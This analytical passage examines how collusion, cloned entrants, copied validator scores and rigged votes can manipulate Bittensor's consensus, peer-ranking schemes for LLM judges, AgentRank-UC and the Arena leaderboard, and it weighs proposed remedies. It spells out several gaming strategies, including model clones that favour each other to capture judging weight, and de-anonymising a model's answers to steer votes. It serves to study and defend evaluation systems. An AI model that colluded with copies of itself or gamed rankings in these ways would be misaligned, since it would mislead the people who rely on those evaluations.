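The original argument that Bittensor resists collusion depends on honest nodes holding more stake than colluding ones. *BitTensor* (Rao, Steeves and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier algorithm in which a node's pay depended on its rank and on how much of the network trusted it. The paper considers a "cabal", a group of nodes that score each other highly without doing useful work.

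In their simulation, the honest group starts with 51% of the stake and the cabal with 49%. A group with a share *s* of the stake receives new tokens in proportion to

$$s \cdot \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(s-0.5)}}$$

The fraction rises steeply around one half. In the first round, the honest group gets 53.5% of the new tokens, slightly more than its share of the stake, so its lead grows. After 11 rounds the cabal has 41%, and after 100 rounds it has 0.01%.

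But the formula is the same for both groups, so if the cabal starts with 51%, the honest group ends up with 0.01%. The simulation shows that the algorithm makes a majority permanent, whoever holds it, but not that the majority will be honest, which the network has no way to check. Given how concentrated Lui and Sun found stake to be, assuming an honest majority means assuming that a few large validators will act honestly.

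Yuma Consensus relies on the same premise, and Bittensor has published simulations that test it. They model 512 nodes, 64 of them validators, with honest validators holding 60% of the stake. If validators on the same side give similar scores, the honest side keeps its 60% of the stake as long as its miners do at least 60% of the useful work. If scores vary widely, with a standard deviation of 0.4 times the average, its miners must do 73%, because varied scores make it easier for a colluder to hide favouritism. Bittensor reports that the standard deviation on real subnets is usually between 0.2 and 0.4 times the average.

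The developers describe the consequence as a "40% stake + 30% utility attack". An operator with 40% of the stake whose miners do 30% of the useful work can gradually earn a majority. Once it holds more than half the stake, its miners no longer need to do useful work. An honest majority today therefore doesn't guarantee one later, even if nobody buys or sells a token.

### Validators who copy

A validator can add stake to the vote without adding evidence, even if it doesn't collude with anyone. Scores on the blockchain are public, so it can skip testing miners and submit its best guess of the next stake-weighted median. Bittensor acknowledges that validators who do this well earn more per staked token than honest ones.

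For example, suppose three honest validators, each with 30% of the stake, judge two miners. They give the first miner 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and the second 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, respectively. A copier with the other 10% of the stake gives both miners 0.5. Neither score exceeds the ceiling, and the copier earns 10.6% of the money paid to validators. It earns 11% more per token than the two honest validators who did not score the miners equally, and it also saves the cost of testing the miners.

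If most validators copy, the result reflects the judgement of the few who still do their own evaluations, even though nearly all of the stake appears to support it. A mistake can also last longer, because the copiers keep voting for the old median after the honest validators have changed their votes.

Bittensor's remedy is to delay publication. Bittensor's *Commit Reveal* describes a system in which validators submit encrypted scores that nobody can read until a set time has passed. The system then decrypts them automatically, using a key from Drand, an independent network that publishes random values on a schedule. In earlier versions, validators had to reveal their scores themselves, so they could wait to see the others' scores and withhold their own if revealing them would have hurt their record.

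According to Bittensor's *commit_reveal_period*, the default delay is one payment round, or about 72 minutes, and a subnet's owner can extend it to 100 rounds. A longer delay makes copied scores more outdated, but the network also pays miners for older work. A new miner could lose its place before its first scores appear, so the owner has to protect newcomers for longer than the delay.

The delay works only if miners' scores change while the new ones are hidden. Bittensor warns that copying will still succeed where performance is stable, and it advises owners to demand constant improvement from miners. Copiers have almost no trouble in a subnet where the same miner stays the best for months. The delay, like the encryption in Proof of Quality, also does nothing to stop one operator with several validators, or colluders who share their scores privately.

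Bittensor's documents conflict on whether the delay is on by default. The guide to the feature, updated on 3 August 2026, lists it as off by default, while *commit_reveal_weights_enabled*, a reference page from July 2026, states that it is on for new subnets. According to both, the subnet's owner can change the setting, so the only way to know whether a subnet hides its scores is to look up the setting's current value on the blockchain.

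## Rankings in which models judge one another and earn weight from the result

Bittensor gives a judge influence in proportion to its stake, which is no evidence of how well it judges. Some researchers instead let a judge earn influence through its own answers, on the theory that a model that answers well can also recognize a good answer. Fortytwo's reputation formula does this in part, since a node gains weight when its answers win. The method needs neither tokens nor known correct answers, but it is circular, because the judges' verdicts determine the ranking that sets each judge's weight. Clones that favor each other can exploit this, because each gain in rank gives their verdicts more weight.

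### Peer Rank

Li, Patel and Du (2023), in *PRD*, adapted the idea from research on students who grade each other's work. Developers at the time mostly relied on one strong model to judge the others, although such a model tended to favour its own answers. In Peer Rank, every model answers the same questions and also judges every pair of answers. Let $W_r^c$ be the share of contests that model *c* wins according to judge *r*, with a tie counting as half a win. The score of model *c* in round *k* is

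$$\text{score}_c^{(k)} = \sum_r \alpha_r^{(k-1)}\, W_r^c$$

where $\alpha_r$ is the weight of judge *r*. All judges start with equal weight. After each round, the method rescales the scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the total becomes 1, and uses the results as the new weights:

$$\alpha_c^{(k)} = \frac{\text{score}_c^{(k)} - \min_d \text{score}_d^{(k)}}{\sum_{e}\left(\text{score}_e^{(k)} - \min_d \text{score}_d^{(k)}\right)}$$

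The rounds continue until the scores stop changing. Suppose three models judge each other, and model C greatly overrates its own answers:

| Judge | A's win rate | B's win rate | C's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

With equal weights, the scores are 0.63, 0.50 and 0.37. A therefore gets two thirds of the weight in the next round, B gets one third and C gets none. C's score then drops to 0.20, because its high rating of itself no longer counts. After a few more rounds, the weights settle at 62.5% for A and 37.5% for B.

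This removes C's bias, but the model in last place always loses its entire vote, even if it judges well. The leader also still has a large influence on its own score. When Li and colleagues gave each model no weight in judging itself, the results got worse.

Clones can turn the same calculation against honest models. Suppose three equally good honest models compete with two clones of a weaker one. The honest judges prefer an honest model's answer to a clone's 80% of the time, while the clones always prefer a clone's answer. Contests between two honest models or two clones split evenly. In the first round, the honest models score 0.490 and the clones score 0.515. The honest models are tied for last place, so they lose all their weight at once. After that, only the clones judge, and they score 0.875 while the honest models score 0.25.

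An ordinary vote would also have put the clones first, but only narrowly. Peer Rank greatly widens their lead, and the final scores no longer show that three of the five judges disagreed. If the honest judges preferred honest answers more than 83% of the time, they would lead the first round and the clones would lose all their weight instead. As in Bittensor's early simulation, the process strengthens whichever side starts ahead. Here the clones can start ahead with only 40% of the judges because they never disagree with one another.

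### PiCO

Ning, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *PiCO*, kept the assumption that better models judge better but replaced the rounds with a search for consistent weights. Five randomly chosen models judge each pair of answers without seeing which models wrote them. A judge may encounter its own answer. Each model *j* then receives a score equal to the total weight of the verdicts in its favour:

$$G_j = \sum_{\text{verdicts}} w_s\, \mathbf{1}[\text{judge } s \text{ prefers } j\text{'s answer}]$$

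PiCO searches for the weights *w* that give the highest correlation between *w* and *G* across all models. The aim is for the models with the most influence to have the highest scores. After each search, PiCO removes the lowest-scoring model from the judging panel, until 60% of the models have been removed. In the main experiment, this leaves six of the 15 models as judges.

A high correlation shows that the weights and scores are consistent with each other, but not that the ranking is correct. In the example with two clones, putting all the weight on the honest models gives a perfect correlation of 1, because honest judges give honest models higher scores, but so does putting all the weight on the clones. The objective therefore rates both solutions equally. If the search settles on the one that favors the clones, removing 60 percent of the five models would eliminate all three honest judges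 and leave only the clones.

Ning and colleagues report that PiCO brings the ranking closer to human preferences. One of their metrics, permutation entropy, measures how irregular the order of neighbouring models is compared with the human ranking, and lower values are supposed to be better. On data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers, Peer Rank scored 1.15 and majority voting 1.27. But permutation entropy is zero for both a perfect ranking and an exactly reversed one, since both are completely regular, so the team also counted how many pairs of models were in the wrong order.

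Both methods date from when researchers were comparing models such as GPT-3.5-Turbo, Vicuna and Alpaca, so their scores are of little use for predicting how well current models would judge one another.

### Weighting judges by consistency

More recent work separates a model's skill as a judge from its skill at answering. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, add a number $\gamma_k$ for each judge to the Bradley–Terry model:

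$$P(\text{judge } k \text{ prefers } i \text{ to } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\gamma_k (s_i - s_j)}}$$

Here $s_i$ is the quality of model *i*, equal to the logarithm of its Bradley–Terry score $\pi_i$. If $s_i$ exceeds $s_j$ by 1, a judge with $\gamma$ = 3 prefers model *i* to model *j* 95% of the time, and a judge with $\gamma$ = 1 does so 73% of the time. A judge with $\gamma$ = 0.05 chooses almost at random. The method estimates the qualities and the $\gamma$ values together, and the judges don't need to be among the models it ranks.

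The estimates from this work cast doubt on the assumption behind Peer Rank and PiCO. Qwen2.5-7B placed 34th when Xu and colleagues ranked 45 models. As a judge on MT-Bench, a set of test conversations, it had a $\gamma$ of 1.80, almost the same as the 1.86 of fifth-placed Qwen3-235B. GLM-4.5-Air placed 22nd, but its $\gamma$ on the 45-model data was close to zero. Peer Rank would have given GLM-4.5-Air more influence than Qwen2.5-7B, which was a much better judge by this measure.

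Ignoring differences between judges can also make a ranking look more certain than it is. In simulations, the confidence intervals of the ordinary Bradley–Terry model missed the true scores more often as the number of comparisons grew, because the intervals kept shrinking around a biased estimate.

On 20 models from the Chatbot Arena data, judge-aware weighting raised the rank correlation with human preferences from 0.970 to 0.996. It also moved GPT-4 from third place to first, which matched common opinion at the time. But GPT-4 scored 0.728 and Claude-v1 scored 0.725, a gap far smaller than the uncertainty in either score.

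Another experiment used a panel of two judges that the team considered good and six that it considered weaker. Weighting raised the rank correlation from 0.832 to 0.921, but this was the correlation with the same method's own ranking from the full data. The result shows that the method can recover its usual ranking from a poor panel, but doesn't show whether that ranking is correct.

### Consistent clones look like good judges

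The judge-aware model assumes that judges' errors are independent once it has accounted for quality and each judge's $\gamma$. Xu and colleagues leave shared biases among similar judges to future work. They also caution that $\gamma$ measures how clearly a judge's verdicts follow the fitted ranking, not whether those verdicts are correct.

This matters because clones are very consistent with each other. Suppose three honest judges compare two answers many times and prefer the better one 90% of the time, while two clones prefer the worse one 99% of the time. The better answer wins 54% of the verdicts, so it comes first in an ordinary Bradley–Terry ranking.

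The judge-aware model must have a positive $\gamma$ for every judge, so it can't represent a judge that reliably picks the worse answer. The nearest it can get is a coin-tosser. It therefore has two ways to explain the verdicts:

| Explanation | Log-likelihood for one verdict from each judge |
|---|---|
| The better answer ranks first and the clones toss coins | −2.36 |
| The worse answer ranks first and the honest judges toss coins | −2.19 |

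The higher value is the better fit, so the model ranks the worse answer first. To prevent this, the honest judges would need to be right more than 92% of the time, compared with 83% under equal weights. Weighting by consistency is useful when bad judges are noisy, but here it helps the bad judges because they are more consistent than the honest ones.

Something similar could happen without any deception. On another dataset, UltraFeedback, four of the five judges with the highest $\gamma$ came from one developer, Moonshot AI. They may be the best judges, but similar training or a preference for similar models could also make them agree with each other and pull the ranking towards their shared opinion. The $\gamma$ values alone can't distinguish these explanations. Xu and colleagues recommend panels that include several model families, which reduces the risk but doesn't show how large it is.

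Duplicated judges would also make the confidence intervals too narrow. An interval's width shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons. If there were four identical copies of every judge, the intervals would be half as wide, even though the copies would add no evidence.

### How weight can flow into a pair of clones

In a simpler calculation, models pass trust directly to one another. Three honest models each give 30% of their trust to two clones and share the remaining 70% among themselves. The clones give all their trust to each other. At each step, every model passes on its current weight in these proportions.

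The honest group keeps 70% of its weight at each step and gets nothing back from the clones. If all five models start with equal weight, the honest models' share drops from 60% to 42% after one step and to less than 2% after ten. Eventually, the clones hold all the weight. This happens even if the honest models give the clones only 10% of their trust, though it takes longer.

One remedy is to return a fraction *a* of all weight to the honest models at each step, before the rest moves on as usual. This requires someone to have identified them as trustworthy in advance. Their share *h* then settles where

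$$h = a + 0.7(1-a)h \quad\Rightarrow\quad h = \frac{a}{1-0.7(1-a)}$$

| Weight returned at each step | Honest share if they give the clones 30% | Honest share if they give the clones 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 15% | 37% | 64% |
| 50% | 77% | 91% |

With 15% returned and 30% given away, each clone still ends up with more than twice the weight of an honest model. The honest group keeps half the weight only if at least 23% is returned. Returning more protects the honest group better, but also makes the result depend more on the original list of trusted models and less on the models' later judgments of one another.

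This remedy is the central idea of EigenTrust, which Sepandar Kamvar, Mario Schlosser and Hector Garcia-Molina published in 2003 for peer-to-peer networks. The calculation can't identify the trusted participants, known as pre-trusted peers, so the people who run the network have to choose them, for example from its founding members. A network that uses EigenTrust therefore needs some of the authority that Douceur considered necessary to keep out false identities.

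Treating every account as equally trusted avoids this choice but gives up much of the protection. If the returned weight goes equally to all five models, the honest share at *a* = 0.5 falls from 77% to 46%. Each new account also receives a share of the returned weight, so if the operator then increases the number of clones from two to ten, the honest share falls to 18%, even if the honest models still give the clones only 30% of their trust.

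The example is a simplified model of trust flow and doesn't reproduce Peer Rank or PiCO. Peer Rank also recalculates weights repeatedly, and a small group can end up with all the weight. But clones can take over Peer Rank only if they score well enough under the honest judges' verdicts and their own combined, whereas any steady leak of trust is enough in the example. PiCO links a model's influence to its standing, as the example does, but searches for weights that fit instead of passing them from model to model. Neither method reserves weight for pre-trusted models, and neither does the judge-aware framework. Judges in that framework gain influence by being consistent, so they have no trust to pass on.

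### A simulated clique in AgentRank-UC

The results above for Peer Rank, PiCO and the judge-aware framework come from models that were not told to collude. *Internet 3.0* (Krishanamachari and Rajesh, 2025) tests its method against deliberate collusion, but only in a simulation. The colluders were artificial agents with similar abilities, so they resemble Sybil nodes more than copies of a real model.

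Their method, AgentRank-UC, is a proposal for marketplaces in which AI agents hire one another. Each agent reports how often it called another agent, how often the work succeeded, and its quality, speed, cost and risk. AgentRank-UC turns these reports into two scores. The usage scores *x* satisfy

$$x = \alpha P^{\top} x + (1-\alpha) v$$

where *P* contains the share of each agent's calls that goes to every other agent and *v* is the prior, a fixed starting share for each agent. This is the trust-flow calculation with $a = 1-\alpha$, so calls from a highly ranked agent count for more. The competence scores *y* follow the same kind of formula but give more weight to calls that went well. The final score is proportional to $x^p y^{1-p}$, where *p* sets the balance between usage and competence.

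Krishanamachari and Rajesh added a clique of 5 to 10 agents that preferred to call each other. Its members were slightly slower and riskier than average and succeeded at about half their tasks, compared with about 80% for the generally strong agents. The simulation ran for 36 rounds and covered three types of task. After the first five rounds, agents used the current ranking to choose whom to call, so a clique that rose in the ranking could also attract honest callers.

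The researchers measured the clique's share of the total ranking score and the average competence of the ten highest-ranked agents outside the clique. The table shows averages over the three tasks in the final round.

| Ranking method | Clique's share of the score | Competence of the top ten outside the clique |
|---|---|---|
| Usage only | 16% | 0.80 |
| AgentRank-UC | 12% | 0.83 |
| Competence only | 8% | 0.84 |
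| Observed success rate | 7% | 0.88 |

AgentRank-UC reduced the clique's share by about a quarter compared with ranking by usage alone. Ranking by competence alone reduced it by almost half and found slightly better agents, so including usage made the ranking worse on both measures in this test. Krishanamachari and Rajesh argue that some weight on usage can help when reports are sparse and noisy. They also regard the success rate as an unrealistic benchmark, because the simulation supplies far more reliable data than an open marketplace would.

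The simulation also let colluders cheat only by calling each other more often. The program decided whether each task succeeded based on the agent's true ability, and the reports reflected that outcome. In a real marketplace, a member of the clique could report that its partner had succeeded every time. This would raise the partner's competence score, which protected the ranking in the simulation.

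Krishanamachari and Rajesh propose several checks against this threat. An agent that receives calls can confirm how many it received, but a colluding partner would confirm any number, and the confirmation doesn't cover quality. The marketplace would also audit 1% to 5% of the reported relationships in each period and penalize agents that lied. The simulation of the clique didn't test these checks, so it gives no estimate of how often they would catch false reports.

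The paper also proves a limit on what a clique can gain by inflating its usage. If *v* gives the clique a combined starting share of $v_S$, its usage score can't exceed $\alpha + (1-\alpha)v_S$. With $\alpha$ at 0.85 and a clique of 10 among 100 equally trusted agents, the limit is 86.5%. The proof for the final score assumes that collusion leaves competence scores unchanged. If usage and competence count equally and the clique has 10% of the competence score, the paper's formula still allows it up to 89% of the final score. The proof rules out only a complete takeover, though a clique might never get close to the limit.

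The limit also rises as the clique adds accounts, because by default, the simulations gave every agent the same starting share. Krishanamachari and Rajesh suggest giving newcomers little influence at first and giving larger starting shares to agents that have verified their identity or staked tokens. The marketplace's operator would then decide which forms of verification count, and so which agents start with more influence.

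## Cloned entrants on the Arena leaderboard

On Arena, the leaderboard formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena, human visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena then computes Bradley–Terry scores from the votes. Because only people vote, a developer who enters several copies of a model gets extra candidates but no extra votes, whereas Sybil nodes in Fortytwo can supply both. Fortytwo also uses Bradley–Terry scores, so it shares any weakness to copied candidates that comes from the scoring.

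### More copies, more luck

Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, asked whether copies help even when voters behave ideally. In their model, every vote follows the Bradley–Terry formula and there is one correct ranking. The only problem is the limited number of votes. Arena typically has tens to hundreds of votes for each pair of models, and the models are close in quality. When the paper was written, the top model beat the 20th in only 58% of their contests.

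On the usual Elo scale, where a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, a 58% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 56 points, or 3 points per place. If a leaderboard has 300 models and 30 votes per pair, each model takes part in about 9,000 contests. Its score then has a standard error of about 3.7 points, so luck alone can easily move it past a neighbour.

A clone has the same quality as the original but receives its own votes, so its score has its own random error. Hays and colleagues call this the lottery-ticket effect. On average, the better of two independent scores is 0.56 standard errors above the true value, and the best of five is 1.16 above it. In the example, the average gain is 2.1 points with two copies and 4.3 with five.

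If *n* producers each have one equally good model and one of them enters *k* copies, that producer takes first place with probability

$$\frac{k}{k+n-1}$$

With ten producers, a single copy wins 10% of the time, two copies win 18%, five win 36% and ten win 53%.

A clone also plays against every other model, which changes their records. This new-competitor effect can help or hurt the clone's owner. Cloning benefits the owner when the added chance of a lucky result outweighs any harm from this effect.

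### When another copy pays

The theorem assumes that producers want to come first on one or more leaderboards, such as the overall ranking or a ranking of models whose weights are public. Each leaderboard has a certain importance to the producer, and these add up to 1. A model is worth cloning if it meets three conditions on some set of leaderboards:

- The leaderboards have a combined importance of at least $\varepsilon$ to the producer.
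- On each of them, the model has a probability of at least $\delta$ of coming first.
- On each of them, there is a probability of at least $\delta$ that none of the producer's models comes first.

Under the theorem, for any fixed positive $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, adding another copy raises the producer's expected payoff if there are enough models and enough votes per pair. A copy doesn't help if the model has no chance of winning or is already certain to win.

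The theorem requires many votes to make the new-competitor effect small, even though cloning exploits a shortage of votes. But if the models differ in quality, enough votes will determine their order, and the conditions on $\delta$ will fail. The theorem therefore applies to close contests, and it doesn't specify how many votes or models are enough.

One step of the proof in the March 2026 version doesn't hold in general. It assumes that the original and the clone are no more likely to both beat every rival than if their results were independent. But they face the same rivals, so both benefit when those rivals score low by chance. With five equal producers, this step implies that a second copy raises the chance of first place from 20% to at least 36%, while the paper's formula gives 33%. Cloning still clearly helps in this case, but the general theorem needs a corrected argument.

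### Simulated clones and a real pair

Hays and colleagues ran simulations that don't depend on the proof. They treated the published scores from Arena's largest leaderboards on 1 January 2026 as the models' true qualities and generated artificial votes, using each leaderboard's average number of votes per pair. They then added one to five clones of one model at a time and measured how far the best-placed copy ranked above the model's position without clones.

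Some models rose seven or more places with one clone. The largest gains were on the Coding, Expert and Multiturn leaderboards, which had fewer than 30 votes per pair. Gains were much smaller on the Text leaderboard, which had more votes. Models in the middle of a tight cluster benefited most, because a few points took them past many rivals. The very best and very worst models gained almost nothing. For example, a model that never falls below third place can't rise by more than two.

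*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) had already shown the effect in a small experiment on the live site. In March 2025, the researchers submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B without telling Arena that they were the same. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which developed Aya-Vision-8B and competes on the leaderboard.

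The margins of error were about 20 points on each side, so the two intervals overlapped. If these were 95% intervals, the scores of identical models would differ by at least 17 points about a quarter of the time. The gap is therefore ordinary luck, which is what cloning exploits, but a single pair can't establish the average gain from cloning. The team also entered two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models ranked between them. Some of that difference may reflect a real difference in quality.

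Singh and colleagues focused mainly on private testing, in which a developer tries several variants on Arena and publishes only the best score. They counted 27 private variants from Meta before the release of Llama 4. Their simulation also showed a benefit from testing more variants, but the paper gives inconsistent figures for it: about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another.

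"The Leaderboard Illusion" recommends that Arena publish every score and limit each provider to, for example, three variants at a time. Publishing every score would end selective reporting, but Hays and colleagues found that producers still benefit from cloning when every entry is public. A limit would reduce that benefit without removing it. If one of ten equally good producers entered three copies and the others entered one model each, it would win 25% of the time instead of 10%.

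### You-Rank-We-Rank

Hays and colleagues propose a rule called You-Rank-We-Rank. Each producer ranks its own models in advance, and no model may then score above one that its producer ranked higher. If $\hat{R}_l$ is the ordinary Bradley–Terry estimate for model *l*, the corrected score of model *j* is

$$\check{R}_j = \min\{\hat{R}_l : l = j \text{ or the producer ranked } l \text{ above } j\}$$

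For example, the two Aya-Vision-8B copies score 1069 and 1052 under the current system, so their producer's best score is 1069. Under the new rule, the producer must first choose which copy to put on top. Its best score stays at 1069 only if it happens to choose the higher-scoring copy. Otherwise, that copy's score drops to 1052, which becomes the producer's best.

Since the copies are identical, the producer can't predict which will score higher. Its best score is equally likely to be 1069 or 1052, the same as if it had entered only one of them. The rule thus removes the benefit of entering a second copy, even if Arena doesn't know that the models are clones.

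The ranking also provides useful information about models that really differ. If producers rank their models correctly, the correction never increases the largest error in the scores. In the simulations, it brought the overall ranking closer to the true one on all six leaderboards. The correction still helped when producers made moderate mistakes, but very inaccurate rankings made the corrected results worse than the ordinary ones.

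### How strong the guarantee is

You-Rank-We-Rank removes the lottery-ticket effect but not the new-competitor effect, so it only approximately protects against cloning. By the theorem, with enough models and votes, entering each distinct model once gives a producer almost as high a payoff as any cloning strategy. This holds for any ranking the producer submits.

The paper's introduction describes the remaining gain as shrinking in proportion to $1/\sqrt{s}$, where *s* is the number of votes per pair. The lemma behind the theorem is weaker. With *m* models, it limits the change in any model's chance of winning to

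$$\frac{C}{\sqrt{m}} + \frac{C_m}{\sqrt{s}}$$

More votes alone don't remove the first term, and the proof allows $C_m$ to grow like $m^{3/4}$. With 300 models and 30 votes per pair, $m^{3/4}/\sqrt{s}$ is about 13. A probability can't change by more than 1, so the bound is useless at this size unless the unknown constant that multiplies 13 is below about 0.08.

The simulations are better evidence that the rule would work on Arena. In them, clones gained almost nothing on average, although some models still rose by up to about two places. The simulations assumed that producers ranked their own models correctly.

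### Reasons to submit a false ranking

A producer may have a reason to misreport how it ranks its own models even if it enters no clones. Suppose it has a closed model A and a slightly worse open-weight model B. Neither can win overall, but B could win the open-weight leaderboard. By bad luck, A scores 1290, while B scores 1310 and its closest open-weight rival scores 1300. An honest ranking puts A above B, so B's score drops to 1290 and B loses to its rival. If the producer had falsely ranked B first, B would have kept its 1310 and won.

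One variant applies the correction separately on each leaderboard. A isn't on the open-weight leaderboard, so its bad luck no longer affects B there. Hays and colleagues prove that an honest ranking is then a producer's best choice with any number of votes, provided the producer enters one copy of each model. However, two models may appear in a different order on different leaderboards, which could confuse users.

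Another variant applies the producer's ranking only when the models' confidence intervals overlap. Clones usually have overlapping intervals, so the rule still limits them. When the intervals don't overlap, the variant uses the ranking from the votes, which prevents a dishonest or mistaken producer ranking from taking effect. The variant adds a small risk that clones will escape the correction because their intervals happen not to overlap.

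Under either variant, a producer that can revise its ranking could enter a clone, wait for its score, then rank a new clone above it, and repeat this until one scores well by chance. The top-ranked model has no cap, so each new clone has another chance at a high score. Arena could require new models to enter at the bottom of their producer's list, but this would disadvantage developers whose newest model is their best. Hays and colleagues leave this problem to future work.

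### One operator registered as several producers

You-Rank-We-Rank doesn't require identifying which models are clones, but it does require identifying which ones share a producer. If the owner of the two Aya-Vision-8B copies registered as two producers, each copy would be alone on its list, so neither would cap the other and the owner's best score would again be 1069. If one of ten equal producers registered nine more times, each time with a copy of its model, it would win 53% of the time, the same as without the rule.

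The rule's correction can lower a model's score but never raise it, so a producer with several different models would also do at least as well by registering each one under a separate producer name. Hays and colleagues take the set of producers as given and don't consider this attack.

Arena has some natural protection against cloned entrants because developers usually want credit for a high rank, and a model under an unknown name brings little publicity until its owner claims it. The platform could also check companies' identities before accepting their models.

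An open network has much less protection, because a wallet can collect a reward without revealing its owner. Fortytwo could ask each operator to rank its own answers in advance, but to know which nodes belong to the same operator, it would first have to solve Douceur's problem of telling identities apart.

### Copies when voters disagree

Copies can also change a ranking even when chance plays no part. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) studied the use of human comparisons to train language models, where the candidates are usually answers. They proved that when voters have different tastes, adding a near-copy can significantly change the scores the standard method produces, even if the data match the population's preferences exactly, so collecting more votes can't fix the problem.

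Suppose 35% of voters prefer A to B to C, 25% prefer A to C to B, and 40% prefer B to C to A. A beats B 60% of the time and C 60% of the time, while B beats C 75% of the time. If each pair receives the same number of votes, Bradley–Terry ranks the candidates by their average win rates.

| Candidate | Average win rate without a clone | With one clone of C |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| B | 57.5% | 63.3% |
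| C | 32.5% | 38.3% |

Adding a copy of C moves B ahead of A, although no voter changed their mind, because B is especially strong against C and that contest now counts twice. This couldn't happen with unlimited votes in the model used by Hays and colleagues, where a single quality scale explains every result. No such scale fits this example. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula implies that A should beat C 82% of the time, but here A beats C only 60% of the time.

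Procaccia and colleagues propose giving similar candidates less weight. They treat possible answers as points in a space and weight each candidate by the share of that space closer to it than to any other candidate. In the example, C and an exact copy would each count half, and A would return to first place. Their own example uses three corners of a square, with weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the last corner reduces the other two weights to 0.34 and 0.24, so the near-copies have a combined weight of 0.42, only slightly more than the original's 0.375.

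In one test, GPT-4o-mini wrote descriptions of Paris and simulated annotators with different tastes. Adding near-copies changed the standard method's top-ranked topic from romance to art but hardly changed the weighted method's scores. The test was built to illustrate the problem and doesn't show how often it occurs in real data.

The weighted method requires information only about which candidates are similar, while You-Rank-We-Rank requires information only about who owns them. Neither remedy solves the problem the other addresses. Weighting doesn't stop a producer from keeping the luckier of two scores. And if B's owner enters the copy of C and honestly ranks it below B, You-Rank-We-Rank doesn't change B's score.

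Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, tested this kind of attack on about 100,000 public Arena votes covering 55 models. For each target model, they looked for the model whose copies would help the target most and added up to ten copies. The biggest gain was 15 places, from 19th to 4th, but most gains were between one and seven places.

These figures probably overstate what an attacker could achieve. The team assumed that every copy would repeat the original's results, but a real copy would draw new votes. Each pair had only about 67 votes on average, so some of the most helpful matchups were probably lucky, and the simulation repeated that luck ten times. When the team gave more weight to wins by strong models, the largest gain fell from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81.

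### Rigged votes

None of these remedies protects Arena from dishonest voters. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) could tell with more than 95% accuracy whether a target model had written an anonymous answer. An attacker could therefore vote for that model whenever it appeared. In an offline simulation without defences, about a thousand votes were enough to change the ranking.

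The attacker also has to wait for the target model to appear. Huang and colleagues needed 3,127 simulated votes but 206,000 prompts to move the fifth-ranked model to first, and so many prompts give a site more chances to notice the attack. Arena already had bot protection and rate limits, and after working with the researchers it began adding logins and reCAPTCHA, a test that screens out bots. At the time, it knew of no attempts to manipulate the ranking. Fleisig and colleagues found that votes on other models can also help, because they change the scores of the target's rivals. The number of votes needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset, so attacking Arena's text leaderboard, which has more than 5 million votes, would take far more votes than attacking a specialised leaderboard.

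## Shared errors among 28 models and the limit of majority voting

A panel can fail even if every model on it is honest, distinct and run by a separate operator, because models from different developers often get the same questions wrong. Several teams have measured how often this happens. These shared errors limit how much a majority vote can improve on a single model. They also help an attacker, who needs fewer Sybil nodes on questions where honest models already lean the wrong way.

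### How often two models give the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often pairs of models chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong. It excludes all other questions because two accurate models agree most of the time by both being right.

The answers came from two public leaderboards. On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models both answered a question wrong, they would choose the same wrong option a third of the time by chance, but the average pair did so 60% of the time. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most with ten options. The average pair chose the same wrong option 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% expected by chance. Nearly every pair on both leaderboards agreed on wrong answers more often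 than chance would predict.

Some of this agreement could arise even if the models had nothing in common. Multiple-choice questions usually include a tempting wrong option, which two unrelated students would often choose too. Agreement above the random baseline therefore doesn't prove that the models are internally similar. The cause hardly matters for voting, because the tempting option receives votes either way.

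Kim and colleagues then looked for features that predict agreement on errors. After allowing for accuracy and other features, two models from the same developer agreed 2.2 percentage points more often on Helm and 6.6 points more often on Hugging Face. A shared base architecture added 7.6 points on Hugging Face. On Helm, an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy also added about 5.5 points, and more if both were accurate. A panel made up of each company's best model would therefore tend to contain models whose mistakes coincide.

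In the most striking case on Helm, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. A network that counted developers instead of nodes would still have treated them as two separate sources.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure called CAPA, for chance adjusted probabilistic agreement:

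$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often two models would choose the same option if each drew its answer from the probabilities it assigns to the options. The chance level, $c_{\text{exp}}$, is the same figure for two independent models with the same accuracies as these two, whose wrong answers are spread evenly across the incorrect options. A value of 0 means the models agree no more than independent ones would, and 1 means complete agreement.

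For example, if two models each put an average probability of 80% on the correct option in four-option questions, the chance level is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 / 3, or 0.653. If they agree 80% of the time, CAPA is 0.42, so the raw figure of 80% would exaggerate their similarity.

Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard. They compared each model only with models of similar accuracy from other developers, and found that the more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions raised similarity only slightly, so difficulty doesn't explain the trend. But the study only compared existing models, so it can't establish that making a given model more capable would make its errors more similar to those of other models.

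### Judges that favour similar models

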